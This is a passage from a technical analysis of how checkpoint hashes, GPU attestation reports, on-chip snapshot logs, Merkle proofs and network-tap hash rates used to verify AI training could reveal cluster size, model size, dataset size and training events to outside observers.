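$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

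The first term is the cost of one save per interval. The second arises because a failure comes once every $M$ on average and destroys half an interval of work. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

$$\tau = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

This is the Young-Daly rule, first proposed in Young's *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval* (1974). An Observer who assumes that the developer follows it can solve for $M$ and divide the chip-hours per failure by the result:

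$$M = \frac{\tau^2}{2\delta}, \qquad N = \frac{m}{M} = \frac{2\delta m}{\tau^2}$$

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and checkpoints are 30 minutes apart, $M$ is 450 minutes, or 7.5 hours. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, that implies a cluster of about 6,700 GPUs.

*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) gives a more exact version of the rule, which lowers the estimate only slightly, to about 6,400. Daly also found that the time needed to restart has no effect on the best interval, so the Observer can ignore it. The method's main advantage is speed, because the Observer needs only a few regular hashes and doesn't have to wait for a failure.

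The Observer has to guess the save time $\delta$, because the arrival of a hash shows when a checkpoint was ready but not how long training stopped to produce it. This is the estimate's main weakness, since the estimate is directly proportional to $\delta$. The next table keeps the interval at 30 minutes and varies the two unknowns.

| GPU-hours per failure | 10-second save | 1-minute save | 5-minute save |
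|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 670 GPUs | 4,000 GPUs | 20,000 GPUs |
| 50,000 | 1,100 GPUs | 6,700 GPUs | 33,000 GPUs |
| 83,500 | 1,900 GPUs | 11,000 GPUs | 56,000 GPUs |

Even an Observer who knew both values could badly misjudge the cluster size, because a developer loses little by ignoring the rule. In the example, the developer loses about 6.7% of the running time with the best interval of 30 minutes, and about 8.3% with an interval of either 15 or 60 minutes. A developer might accept the extra 1.7% to use a round number or save disk space. But the estimate depends on the square of the interval, so for the same 6,700 GPUs, the Observer would estimate 27,000 if the developer saved every 15 minutes and 1,700 if it saved every hour.

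Practice at Meta suggests that developers choose round numbers for checkpoint intervals. Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs on their clusters typically saved once an hour and took about five minutes to write each checkpoint, though they note that they could not enforce any particular interval. At the larger cluster's failure rate, the rule gives an interval of 66 minutes for a job on 4,096 GPUs, so saving hourly is close to the best choice. For a job on 1,024 GPUs, it gives two hours and ten minutes. If both jobs saved hourly, an Observer who knew the correct failure rate and save time would estimate 4,900 GPUs for each, which is fairly close for the first job but nearly five times the actual size of the second.

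Once an Observer has seen enough restarts to measure $M$ directly, the checkpoint interval adds nothing to the estimate of cluster size. It could still provide a rough check before the first few crashes.

### Training systems that weaken the link

Both estimators assume that a run stops to save, stops again when a chip fails, and reloads from disk. Developers have strong commercial reasons to avoid all three, since idle chips are expensive. Each improvement also makes cluster size harder to estimate from the log, even if nobody intended it as a defence against Observers.

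The first change is to save in the background. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), a full save on a large system takes several minutes, but training typically stops only for seconds. Only those seconds count as $\delta$. Take a cluster of 4,096 GPUs with a failure about every 12 hours. If each save stopped training for one minute, the developer's best interval would be 38 minutes. If it stopped training for three seconds, the best interval would be under nine minutes. An Observer who saw hashes at the shorter interval and still assumed one-minute saves would mistake the 4,096 GPUs for 82,000. Restart counts are less affected, because the run still crashes and reloads. However, each crash leaves a shorter gap, because more frequent saves mean less lost work.

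Developers can also keep checkpoints in the machines' memory. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that, in tests of ByteDance's system, training with in-memory checkpoints kept more than 99% of its normal speed. With so little slowdown, a developer can save almost continuously and write a permanent copy to disk only occasionally. If the agreement requires commitments only for the copies on disk, the time between them no longer depends much on the failure rate.

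Spare machines shorten the restart itself. The *LLM360 K2* (2025) team trained on 60 servers, kept four more in reserve, and swapped one in whenever hardware failed, which happened almost every week. ByteDance also keeps standby machines ready, and after code changes its system restarted jobs in about a minute, eleven times faster than resubmitting them. Spares combined with in-memory checkpoints might hide a crash from an Observer. If a restart took one minute and lost a single step, the delay would be no larger than the ordinary variation between intervals. With spares alone, the crash would still be visible, because the run would have to repeat the work since its last checkpoint. Spares also cause a small undercount of the cluster's size, because idle machines seldom interrupt a run, but K2's four spares were only 6% of its servers.

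Very large clusters take longer to restart, so the shortest delay after a crash might give an Observer one more clue to a cluster's size. Salpekar and colleagues found that the time to set up connections between GPUs grew from 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds for 98,000, and that a full restart at the larger size took up to ten minutes. The clue is weak because these measurements come from one company's software and the team could not repeat them.

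With a failure every 18 minutes and ten minutes lost each time, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would spend only 44% of its time on useful work. To keep training through failures, Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When they killed one group, the other 11 stopped for about three minutes and then continued without it. The missing group later rejoined by copying the current state from the others' memory, which paused training for about another 100 seconds. They calculate that a stall of about three minutes per failure would raise useful time to 80%. They ran this test at full scale only once, and briefly. The approach is not unique to Meta, as the paper quotes Google as saying that its Gemini training system also continues with fewer chips after a local failure.

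An Observer would find such a run very hard to interpret. The GPUs write a permanent checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, and use it only if the entire system has to restart. An Observer who applied the Young-Daly rule, assuming a one-minute save and the Llama 3 failure rate, would estimate 5,400 GPUs, about an eighteenth of the true number. The simple form of restart counting would also fail. The run never goes back to an old checkpoint, and almost every interval contains at least one failure, so there would be few normal intervals to compare with the long ones.

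Some information would remain, because at one failure every 18 minutes and three minutes lost each time, the average interval would stretch from 33 minutes to about 40. An Observer who knew the undisturbed interval and the length of each stall could divide the extra seven minutes by three to estimate about two failures per interval. But both numbers are internal to the developer. Salpekar and colleagues have also since found fixes that should halve the time lost when a group fails.

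## Counting chips from snapshot hashes and attestation reports

Restart counts give poor estimates of cluster size mainly because the Observer has to use a failure rate from another cluster. Shavit's on-chip logging avoids this problem. Each monitored chip hashes the weights in its memory at random moments, at an average rate $f$ set by the rules, so anyone who knows the rules knows $f$.

A chip that runs for $T$ days produces $fT$ snapshot hashes on average, and $N$ chips produce $NfT$. An Observer who has counted $n$ hashes can therefore estimate

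$$N = \frac{n}{fT}$$

At Shavit's example rate of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, 100,000 chips produce about 10,000 hashes a day. Because the snapshots are random and independent, a count of $n$ hashes has a standard error of $\sqrt{n}$, which here is 100 hashes, or 1%. One day's hashes would give an estimate of 100,000 chips, plus or minus 1,000.

Smaller clusters take longer to measure. A run on 4,096 chips would produce about 410 hashes a day, enough to reduce the error to 10% in six hours. Counting restarts would take about fifty days to reach the same precision, even if the Observer had the right failure rate.

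The Observer could also detect changes in the number of chips. If the owner of 100,000 chips switched on another 4,096, the daily count would rise by about 410, nearly three times the typical random difference between two days. Comparing three days of counts before the change with three days after it would remove most of the doubt.

The formula counts chips that are switched on, whether or not they are training anything. Shavit's firmware has a tiny chance of taking a snapshot at each clock cycle, so an idle chip takes snapshots too. Many processors slow their clocks when idle to save power, so they would take fewer snapshots, and the estimate would fall between the number of chips switched on and the number at work. The estimate would also leave out any chips that the rules exempt from logging.

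### Hashes sent at once and hashes kept on the chip

If the chips send their hashes straight to a server, the Verifier hardly needs the formula, because each chip signs its hashes with its own key and the signature identifies the chip. The chance that an active chip has sent at least one hash after $T$ days is $1-e^{-fT}$, which is 95% after 30 days. By then the Verifier would have a list of about 95,000 of the 100,000 chips and the times each one reported.

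A single chip reports too rarely for the Verifier to follow it from day to day, since one active chip in twenty would send no hashes for a month by chance. Groups are much easier to follow, because a hall of 1,000 chips sends about 100 hashes a day and the chance of three hours without any is about one in 270,000. A Verifier who knew which chips were in the hall would notice within hours that someone had switched it off. The Prover could not blur the timing by holding hashes back, because each chip stays frozen until the server acknowledges its hash. An eavesdropper could not read the signatures but could count the messages and use the formula to estimate the number of chips.

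If the hashes stay on the chips until an inspection, the Verifier learns far less. Shavit calculates 771 inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips, or about 63 a month. Suppose half the chips had been off all month and the logs showed which hashes were recent. From the 63 logs, the Verifier would estimate the active share at 50%, with a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points.

This protection depends on what else the Prover has to report. In Shavit's overview of the scheme, the Prover must report every logged snapshot to the Verifier, along with hashes of the matching training transcript, and inspections help to catch a Prover that hides snapshots. In a later passage, the Prover must provide transcripts only for the chips that the Verifier samples. Under the stricter version, the Verifier gets the full count of snapshots no matter where the chips store their hashes. Monthly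 reporting, if allowed, would hide daily changes, but a month's 300,000 hashes would still give the average number of active chips to within about 0.2%.

### What a GPU attestation contains

Snapshot logging is still a proposal, but GPU owners already use attestation. Whoever wants proof about a chip is called the relying party. This might be a Verifier, or a customer about to send private data to a rented GPU. The relying party picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and hashes of the firmware and driver code it has loaded, which are called measurements.

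Checking software then confirms that the nonce matches, which rules out an old report. It checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads from the individual GPU to Nvidia, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware. It also queries a revocation service to check whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of the certificates. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result. The table shows the main fields and what an Observer could infer from them.

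| Field | Purpose | What an Observer could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Proves that the report is fresh | The chip was on at that moment |
| Device identifier and certificate status | Link the report to one genuine chip | How many different chips report, and when each one returns |
| Hardware model | Identifies the type of GPU | The make-up of the fleet |
| Driver and VBIOS versions (the VBIOS is the firmware that starts the GPU) | Select the right reference values | When the owner updates its software |
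| Result of the comparison | Detects altered firmware | Which chips have a faulty or unusual installation |
| Secure-boot and debug status | Show whether protections are on | Which chips someone has opened for debugging |
| Connections to NVSwitches (optional) | Show how GPUs are linked | Which GPUs share a server or rack |

A count of device identifiers has no statistical error, unlike a count of snapshot hashes. But the fields in an attestation report don't show what the chip is running or how busy it is. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) makes the same point about attestation tools in general. An Observer has to infer use from when the reports arrive.

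### What the vendor's servers see

Nvidia offers to do the checking through its Remote Attestation Service. The service receives the GPU's report, fetches the reference values, calls the revocation service and returns a signed result. According to the privacy notice in Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, Nvidia collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and promises to delete them once it no longer needs them to run the service, keep it secure or fix faults. Nvidia can also see when each request arrives, so it could build a record of which chip attested, when, and from what address.

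Customers can also check reports on their own machines, as Nvidia's command-line tool does by default, according to its *Introduction*. The report then isn't sent to the Remote Attestation Service, but the tool still has to look up reference values and revocation status. If it uses Nvidia's servers for both, the lookups reveal a good deal to Nvidia.

Reference file names include hardware and version details. Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives a sample request for a file called NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, which identifies a Hopper-generation GPU and its exact driver version. Nvidia's *API Documentation* for the revocation service explains that a request identifies the certificate being checked. When that certificate belongs to one GPU, the request shows Nvidia which chip is attesting. Local checking therefore hides the full report from Nvidia, but not necessarily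 the chip's identity or the time of the check.

An owner could reduce these lookups by keeping copies of the reference files on its own server, since the tool accepts other addresses for both services. Revocation answers are harder to reuse, because one of the checks in *GPU Claims* is that the answer contains the nonce from the latest request. An old answer would fail that check, although a relying party might accept it anyway.

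Intel has already made a similar change with its processors. Under its older scheme, EPID, relying parties sent each report to Intel for checking. Its successor, DCAP, lets a data centre cache its machines' certificates locally and check reports without contacting Intel each time. Intel still receives some information when a machine registers or fetches a certificate, and a certificate request includes the machine's patch level. According to its documentation for the certificate service, Intel keeps standard metadata about a machine even if it discards the machine's root keys. Intel could therefore learn about new machines and some updates, but a local cache would hide the start of each job.

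This protection covers the processor's reports but not the GPU's. Intel also runs an online service, Trust Authority, that can attest a processor and an Nvidia GPU together. Intel says the service forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and returns an error if Nvidia's service is unavailable, so both companies see the attestation. Nvidia would presumably receive the request from Intel's address instead of the customer's, but the certificate would still identify the GPU.

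### What triggers a report

A common trigger for attestation is the start of a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the hardware shields from the host's operators. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, explain that such a machine typically verifies its GPU before extending the protection to it. In their system, users also check the remote machine before sending it data, and a separate service releases encryption keys only to machines with the right measurements. If the physical server reboots, the virtual machine has to restart and the checks run again.

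The need for decryption keys also triggers attestation in ordinary products. According to Nvidia's documentation for confidential containers (software packages that run in a protected environment), opening encrypted software images and sealed secrets depends on attestation. If a developer keeps its training code or data encrypted, each server may have to attest before it can join the run.

These triggers produce bursts of reports. Take an invented run like the earlier one, in which the time between checkpoints rose from 60 to 75 minutes after a pause on 21 March. The developer trains on 4,096 GPUs in 512 servers, and every GPU attests when its virtual machine starts.

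| Time | Reports | Chips | Driver | Likely event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 08:30 | 4,096 | Not seen before | Old | The run starts on 512 servers |
| 9 March, 02:15 | 8 | Not seen before | Old | A spare server replaces a broken one |
| 21 March, 16:15 | 3,280 | Seen before | New | The developer updates the driver and resumes on 410 servers |
| 12 April, 11:00 | 1,024 | Not seen before | New | The developer adds 128 servers |

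Checkpoint hashes alone could not show why the run slowed on 21 March. The attestation reports make a loss of chips the obvious explanation, because the 3,280 GPUs that returned are almost exactly the number the slowdown implies. Even if anonymous attestation removed the identifiers, the size of each burst would still support this conclusion.

Some events would be missing from the attestation reports or hard to pick out. If a training program crashes and restarts inside virtual machines that are still running, the GPUs may not attest again. A spare server might have attested days before it replaced a broken one, so its reports would not show when the breakdown happened. On a cluster that serves a chatbot, the operator may start and stop virtual machines all day as demand changes, and the resulting reports would make the start of a training run harder to spot.

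Firmware and driver updates are easier to recognise, because the same chips reappear with a different version. An owner that updates a few servers at a time would produce small bursts of requests over several days. Nvidia generates new reference files with each driver and VBIOS build, according to the *Introduction* to its reference-value service. A first request for a new file therefore suggests that someone is installing that version, even if the request does not identify a chip. An attacker could also use version numbers to look for drivers with known security holes.

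On-chip logging might also create a burst of attestation reports. Shavit warns that a Prover could put off installing the logging firmware until just before an inspection. To prevent this, chips may have to attest at an earlier date that they have the new firmware, and the Verifier would then receive a report from every chip covered by the rule.

### What topology evidence adds

NVSwitches are chips that connect the GPUs in a server or rack at high speed. The optional field in the attestation result identifies a GPU's physical connections to them, so an Observer can group the GPUs that share switches. The 4,096 reports might come from 512 servers with eight GPUs each, or from about 57 racks with 72 each. A rival would learn what kind of system the developer had bought, and could see whether a burst of eight reports came from one server or from single GPUs in several.

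This evidence cannot show which servers work together on a run, because NVSwitch links stop at the edge of the server or rack, and ordinary network cards connect one server or rack to another. Nvidia publishes reference values for some of those cards, and a wiki page from the IETF, which sets internet standards, gives an example for the ConnectX-7. A request for a card's reference values would reveal the type of card but not what it is connected to.

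A Verifier might have good reason to ask for evidence of how chips are connected. Shavit suggests that chips for education or small research projects could be exempt from monitoring if their connections made large-scale training impossible, but leaves open how a Verifier would confirm this. Under such a rule, disclosing how GPUs are grouped would be part of the agreement.

The layout inside a chip can identify it even without a certificate. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented five GPUs and measured how long each part of the processor took to reach different regions of memory. The timing pattern of one GPU stayed almost unchanged through six hours at full load. A simple classifier also told two GPUs apart without error, but they were different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that the method can separate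 two chips of the same model. The pattern also revealed the type of chip. On a B200, which has two joined dies, memory access took 30 clock cycles longer when it crossed from one die to the other.

Only someone who can run a program on the GPU can take these timings, which excludes most Observers. A Verifier that required such a test, or a cloud customer who ran one, could recognise a chip even if its attestation reports were anonymous.

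### Fleet software and a direct view of use

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software makes much of this inference unnecessary for Nvidia itself. It became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026), and is free for owners of Nvidia data-centre GPUs. A small program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's *Configuration* page lists the defaults as health readings every minute, an inventory every hour and an attestation every 24 hours. The readings include power and utilisation, so Nvidia's documentation supports the main point of the second-hand press account described earlier. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

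The daily attestation reveals less than the readings. According to Nvidia, it covers only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It arrives on schedule whether the chip is busy or idle. A chip that stops reporting has probably gone offline.

The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe a feature that analyses bursts of GPU errors and indicates whether they disrupted a job. Cloud providers can see the results, so they could have a partial record of their tenants' crashes without having to infer them from gaps between hashes.

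| Party | What it can learn from attestation | What it can learn from Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip identity, firmware, sender's address and time, if it does the checking | Power, temperature and utilisation, by default every minute |
| Cloud host | When it starts each customer's machines, which it knows anyway | Alerts about tenants' GPUs, including disrupted jobs |
| Relying party | Identity, model, versions and connections of the chips it asks about | A signed inventory report, if the owner provides one |

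The software can also estimate a GPU's location from how long its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reports that this is about as accurate as locating a device by its IP address. More measuring points would allow a closer estimate. Alpay and Alpay used 169 network probes around the world to place a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre.

When Nvidia first presented the software, Tom's Hardware noted that it was optional, which limited its value against smuggling. Some overseas cloud companies will now have to use it, but other owners can send readings less often, leave out the metrics or write everything to local files. A company required to use it for a government audit would presumably have less choice.

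### Why a chip registry does not make the counts redundant

In Shavit's scheme, the Verifier has a directory of chip owners, which it needs to choose chips for inspection. An international body would compile the directory by tracking chips from the factory, and update it when owners resell or lose them. If the Verifier already knows that a company owns 100,000 chips, counting them again may seem to reveal nothing new.

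But the directory only shows which chips a company owns, while how many it uses and when can reveal its plans. Suppose a company's chips send 6,000 snapshot hashes a day in May and 9,500 a day in June. The directory lists 100,000 chips in both months, but the number switched on has risen from about 60,000 to 95,000. A rival might reasonably suspect that a large training run has begun.

Owners and users of chips are also often different organisations. If a developer rents 20,000 GPUs from a cloud company, the directory lists only the cloud company. A burst of 20,000 attestation reports from one site would show that a large customer had started work, and an Observer who knew of a recent contract could guess which customer. An eavesdropper may have no access to the directory, so even the total number of chips would be new information to them.

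The objection is stronger for a company that never switches its chips off, which may be common among large developers because idle chips are expensive. The snapshot count would then stay close to the number in the directory, and only bursts of attestation reports would indicate a change. Neither kind of record proves that a chip is training a model. A GPU can attest every morning and then do nothing all day, and a snapshot hash doesn't reveal what the chip held in memory unless someone examines the preimage.

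Monfared and colleagues tested a more direct way to measure GPU use. A challenger sends the GPU small computing puzzles and times the answers, which take longer if the chip is busy with other work. The method is meant for challengers that trust neither the GPU nor its host. A Verifier that adopted it would learn how busy each chip was, and so might an eavesdropper who could time the messages in both directions.

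## What the number and size of committed objects show

Every SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so a single commitment doesn't reveal the size of its preimage to an Observer. But verification usually produces more than one commitment. A list of hashes grows with every item, and a proof that an item belongs to a Merkle tree gets longer as the tree grows. The Prover also has to store the preimages at full size. An Observer could use these sizes to estimate how much data a model trained on, how many parameters (individual weights) it has, and how much traffic enters and leaves a data centre.

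### Counting the training data

In the detailed procedure at the end of Shavit's paper, the hashed training transcript includes a sequence of hashes of the training data points. For a language model, a data point would normally be a sequence of tokens of fixed length. A run on 15 trillion tokens, cut into sequences of 8,192, would produce

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}}{8{,}192} \approx 1.83 \times 10^{9}$$

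hashes, or about 59 GB of them. A Verifier that knows the sequence length can multiply it by the number of hashes and get the 15 trillion tokens back. If it wrongly assumes sequences of 4,096 tokens, it will get half that.

The same list would help explain a slowdown in training. In the invented run whose checkpoint interval rose from 60 to 75 minutes, the arrival times alone could not show the cause. If each batch held 2,048 sequences and the developer saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, there would be 1,024,000 data hashes between two checkpoints before the slowdown. Each possible cause would affect that number differently.

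| Cause of the slowdown | Data hashes between checkpoints afterwards |
|---|---|
| Batches a quarter larger | 1,280,000 |
| Sequences twice as long, with the same number of tokens per batch | 512,000 |
| A fifth fewer chips | 1,024,000 |

The Verifier already needs to know which data hashes belong between which checkpoints to choose a stretch of training to repeat. If it also knows that there are 500 steps between checkpoints, it can work out the batch size. Shavit concludes that the procedure discloses no sensitive information and lists hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, among the things it protects. Batch size is a hyperparameter, so the conclusion is too strong if the Prover lists every data point.

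Repeated data would also be visible, because identical sequences have identical hashes unless the Prover adds a random number to each. If a developer trained three times on the same 5 trillion tokens, every hash would appear three times, even if the sequences were shuffled between passes. Cutting the text into sequences at different points on each pass would hide the repetition but not the total number of tokens.

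### What a Merkle proof still shows

The Prover could instead put the 1.83 billion hashes into a Merkle tree and report only the root, which doesn't reveal how many there are. A Verifier's request for a sample of the data would partly reveal the number, because the proof that a sequence belongs to the tree contains one hash per level, and a balanced tree of $n$ items has $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ levels. For this tree, the proof contains 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

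A proof of 31 steps means the tree has between $2^{30}$ and $2^{31}$ items, or roughly 1.07 to 2.15 billion. At 8,192 tokens per item, the dataset has between 8.8 and 17.6 trillion tokens. Anyone who sees one proof can therefore estimate the dataset's size to within a factor of two, unless the Prover pads the tree to an agreed depth.

The Verifier may already know the exact number, because it must know how many items there are to draw a fair random sample. The proof's length would be more useful to an eavesdropper, who could infer the number of steps from the size of an encrypted message. If the secure environment checked the proofs itself and reported only whether they passed, nobody outside it would see their length.

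Some Merkle structures reveal exactly how many items have been committed. Cankaya suggests that network taps could sign the roots of Merkle mountain ranges, so that a Prover could not drop commitments undetected on their way to the Verifier. A Merkle mountain range suits a list that keeps growing. It consists of several complete trees, each holding a number of items that is a power of two. Thirteen items, for example, make trees of eight, four and one. Anyone who knows the heights of the trees can calculate the total number of items.

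Other designs record the amount of data openly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a log that counts the operations used to create a model. When outside data enters the computation, the log could record the data's hash and amount, and an auditor who had inspected the data could later supply a matching hash. If the rules require such a log, disclosing the amount of data is part of the agreement.

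### From checkpoint size to model size

Encryption hides the contents of a checkpoint but barely changes its length. A company that stores encrypted checkpoints for a developer can read their size from its own records, and an eavesdropper can measure it as the checkpoints cross the network. Cankaya's design limits this exposure because the verification system sends no confidential data out of the monitored site, even encrypted. But a developer might still keep backups elsewhere. Under Shavit's scheme, the developer might have to send checkpoints to a neutral cluster at another site.

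The Observer has to know what a checkpoint contains to convert its file size into a number of parameters. Chips commonly calculate with 16-bit weights, while the software also keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy. Adam, the usual optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), stores two more 32-bit values for each parameter: a running average of the gradient, which indicates how the parameter should change, and a running average of the gradient's square. Training cannot resume smoothly without these averages.

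*TierCheck* (2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter in a full checkpoint, two for the 16-bit weight and four for each of three 32-bit values. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a full checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which also gives at least 14 bytes per parameter. At 14 bytes each, a checkpoint of 5.67 TB would contain about 405 billion parameters, as many as Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

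Not every developer saves all four values. The training system in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) leaves out the 16-bit weights because it can rebuild them from the master copy, so its checkpoints need only 12 bytes per parameter. A checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model was 1,863.33 GiB (about 2 TB), within 0.04 GiB of the predicted size. An Observer who knew the format could calculate the number of parameters to within about 0.002%, but one who assumed 14 bytes per parameter would get 143 billion, which is 14% too low.

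Smaller formats cause larger errors. *M+Adam* (2026) tests training with weights and optimiser values in 16 bits, on models of up to a billion parameters. Storing each weight with two optimiser values then takes six bytes per parameter. *BitSnap* (2025) reports compressing the 16-bit weights by a factor of 16 and the optimiser's data by a factor of two. If the master copy counts as optimiser data, this reduces 14 bytes per parameter to about 6.1. The table applies each format to the same 5.67 TB file.

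| What the checkpoint contains | Bytes per parameter | Parameters implied |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, master copy and two optimiser values | 14 | 405 billion |
| Master copy and two optimiser values | 12 | 473 billion |
| The 14-byte format after BitSnap's compression | 6.1 | 926 billion |
| Weights and two optimiser values, all in 16 bits | 6 | 945 billion |
| 32-bit weights only | 4 | 1.4 trillion |
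| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 2.8 trillion |

Public checkpoints vary nearly as much in bytes per parameter. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) lists sizes that work out to two bytes per parameter for BLOOM, four for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and about twelve for GPT-2, presumably because GPT-2's files include optimiser values. TransNormer, another 7-billion-parameter model, is listed as 16-bit but takes up more than four bytes per parameter, so an Observer who relied on the label would estimate that it has 15 billion parameters.

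A second file can help identify the format. Developers usually drop the optimiser values when they prepare a model for use. If an Observer saw a run's 5.67 TB checkpoints and later a file of 0.81 TB, the ratio of seven would fit a checkpoint with 14 bytes per parameter and a 16-bit model. A ratio of six would suggest the 12-byte format. But a ratio of three could mean six bytes per parameter in the checkpoint and two in the model, or twelve and four, so the parameter count sometimes remains uncertain by a factor of two.

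The Observer also has to separate checkpoints from other records kept for audits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets customers check how a cloud company fine-tuned a model for them. For 2,048 training examples on a model with 8 billion parameters, the company had to store 131 to 201 GB, depending on the settings. The 16-bit weights of such a model take up only 16 GB. Most of the rest was intermediate results of the calculation, so the total volume would be a poor guide to the model's size.

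An Observer who knew the numbers of parameters and tokens could estimate the computation used for training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations for 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. This estimate would be too high for a mixture-of-experts model, because a checkpoint contains all the parameters but the model uses only some of them for each token. Shavit lists total computation as something a Verifier might check, so an agreement may disclose it anyway. The total would not necessarily reveal how the developer divided the computation between a larger model and more data, a design decision that rivals would like to know.

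### Counting the pieces of a model

Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them in several ways at once. *TierCheck* describes the main ones. Tensor parallelism divides individual tables of weights among chips, and pipeline parallelism gives successive layers of the model to different machines. Developers also run several copies of the model on different data, and can divide the optimiser values among the copies to save memory.

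In the run on 4,096 chips, the developer might divide each table among eight chips and the layers among 16 groups of machines, splitting the model into 128 pieces, or shards. The run would then have 32 copies of the model. If the developer committed to each shard separately, every checkpoint would produce 128 hashes at once. The Observer would learn that one copy of the model occupied 128 chips, but not whether the division was 8 by 16 or 4 by 32. If each chip also saved its part of the optimiser values as a separate file, and the developer hashed each file, those files would add 4,096 hashes, one for each chip.

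Shavit's random snapshots avoid this problem. According to the paper, a Verifier with the hash of one shard does not know how many other shards there are. Collecting more hashes would not help, because two chips with the same shard would almost never produce the same hash. Chips take snapshots at different moments, and the weights change at every step.

Shavit also mentions the alternative of having a central server coordinate less frequent snapshots. If that server triggered all the chips during the same step, the 32 copies of each shard should have identical weights and therefore identical hashes. The Verifier would receive 4,096 hashes with only 128 different values, each repeated 32 times, and would know the number of shards and the number of copies.

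For ordinary checkpoints, the number of files depends on the saving software. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a checkpoint as many different objects spread over many files. In its tests, the amount of data saved per GPU stayed almost constant as models grew. In such a setup, a larger total would suggest more GPUs. Olmo-core saves weights independently of how the chips are arranged, so the next run can arrange them differently.

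The public checkpoints in *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* also show that file count is an unreliable guide to model size or GPU count. Three models of about 7 billion parameters are stored in one, three and eleven files. BLOOM was trained on 384 GPUs but is stored in 72 files, which does not divide evenly into 384. It has 70 layers, so the developers probably saved one file per layer and two for the remaining parts.

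In some systems, the number of commitments depends by design on the number of layers in the model. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the cloud company sends the customer hashes of the intermediate results at the edges of each block of layers. A block has four layers by default, so a 32-layer model has nine edges. Each edge needs two hashes per step, one for results passing forwards and one for gradients passing back, so the customer receives 18 hashes per step for a 32-layer model and would receive 42 for an 80-layer model. The customer could therefore estimate the depth of a secret model to within a few layers, although it needs to know roughly how many layers there are to choose which to check.

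The system hides the size of the tables of numbers better. For language models, it cuts each table into chunks of 4,096 values, hashes the chunks in parallel, and hashes the results together into a single commitment. If the company sent the chunk hashes separately, the customer could multiply the number of hashes by 4,096 to get the size of the table.

### Hash rate as a traffic meter

If a network tap produces one hash for every fixed amount of traffic, the number of hashes reveals the amount of traffic. Cankaya and colleagues call the number of network frames behind each hash the hashing boundary, and use 150 frames as an illustration. At that setting, the 200 million small frames a second from their chatbot cluster would produce 1.33 million hashes a second. If the rate fell to 0.9 million overnight, the Observer could infer that the chatbot's output had fallen by about a third.

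A checkpoint upload would appear as a burst. Data centres often move large files in "jumbo" frames, which hold up to 9,000 bytes according to Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*. A 5.67 TB checkpoint would fill 630 million of these frames and produce 4.2 million hashes. The burst would last just under two minutes on a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Because a training cluster's outside link is otherwise quiet, the Observer could see when the upload happened and estimate the file's size.

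On the chatbot cluster, the same upload would be hard to notice if the tap counted frames, because the upload's frames are few and large. Counting bytes would make it obvious. The table compares the two rules and uses 30,000 bytes because that is the size of 150 of the chatbot's frames.

| Traffic | Volume per second | Hashes per second, one per 150 frames | Hashes per second, one per 30,000 bytes |
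|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 40 GB | 1,330,000 | 1,330,000 |
| Checkpoint upload | 50 GB | 37,000 | 1,670,000 |

The upload adds less than 3% to the hash rate if each hash covers a fixed number of frames, but more than doubles the rate if each hash covers a fixed number of bytes. Counting frames also makes the size of any burst uncertain, because 4.2 million hashes could represent 5.67 TB in jumbo frames or 0.95 TB in ordinary 1,500-byte frames.

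The tap papers do not settle which rule to use. Cankaya lists the number of packets or bytes per hash as an open research question, and says only that the Prover and the Verifier must agree on a fixed scheme. Cankaya and colleagues treat the number of frames per hash as a tradeoff between storage and recomputation. Hashing every frame separately would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year, while hashing frames in groups of 150 would produce about 1.3 petabytes.

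Hashing traffic in larger groups does little to hide a checkpoint. Even if each hash covered 100 GB, the upload would produce about 57 hashes, enough to measure its size to within about 2%. Producing one hash per fixed period of time would remove the signal, because the rate would no longer depend on the amount of traffic.

Another measure in Cankaya and colleagues' design would weaken the signal as a side effect. They propose fixing the number of packets per connection in each short time window, to stop a Prover from hiding messages in the packet flow. The hash rate would then follow the number of open connections instead of the volume of data.

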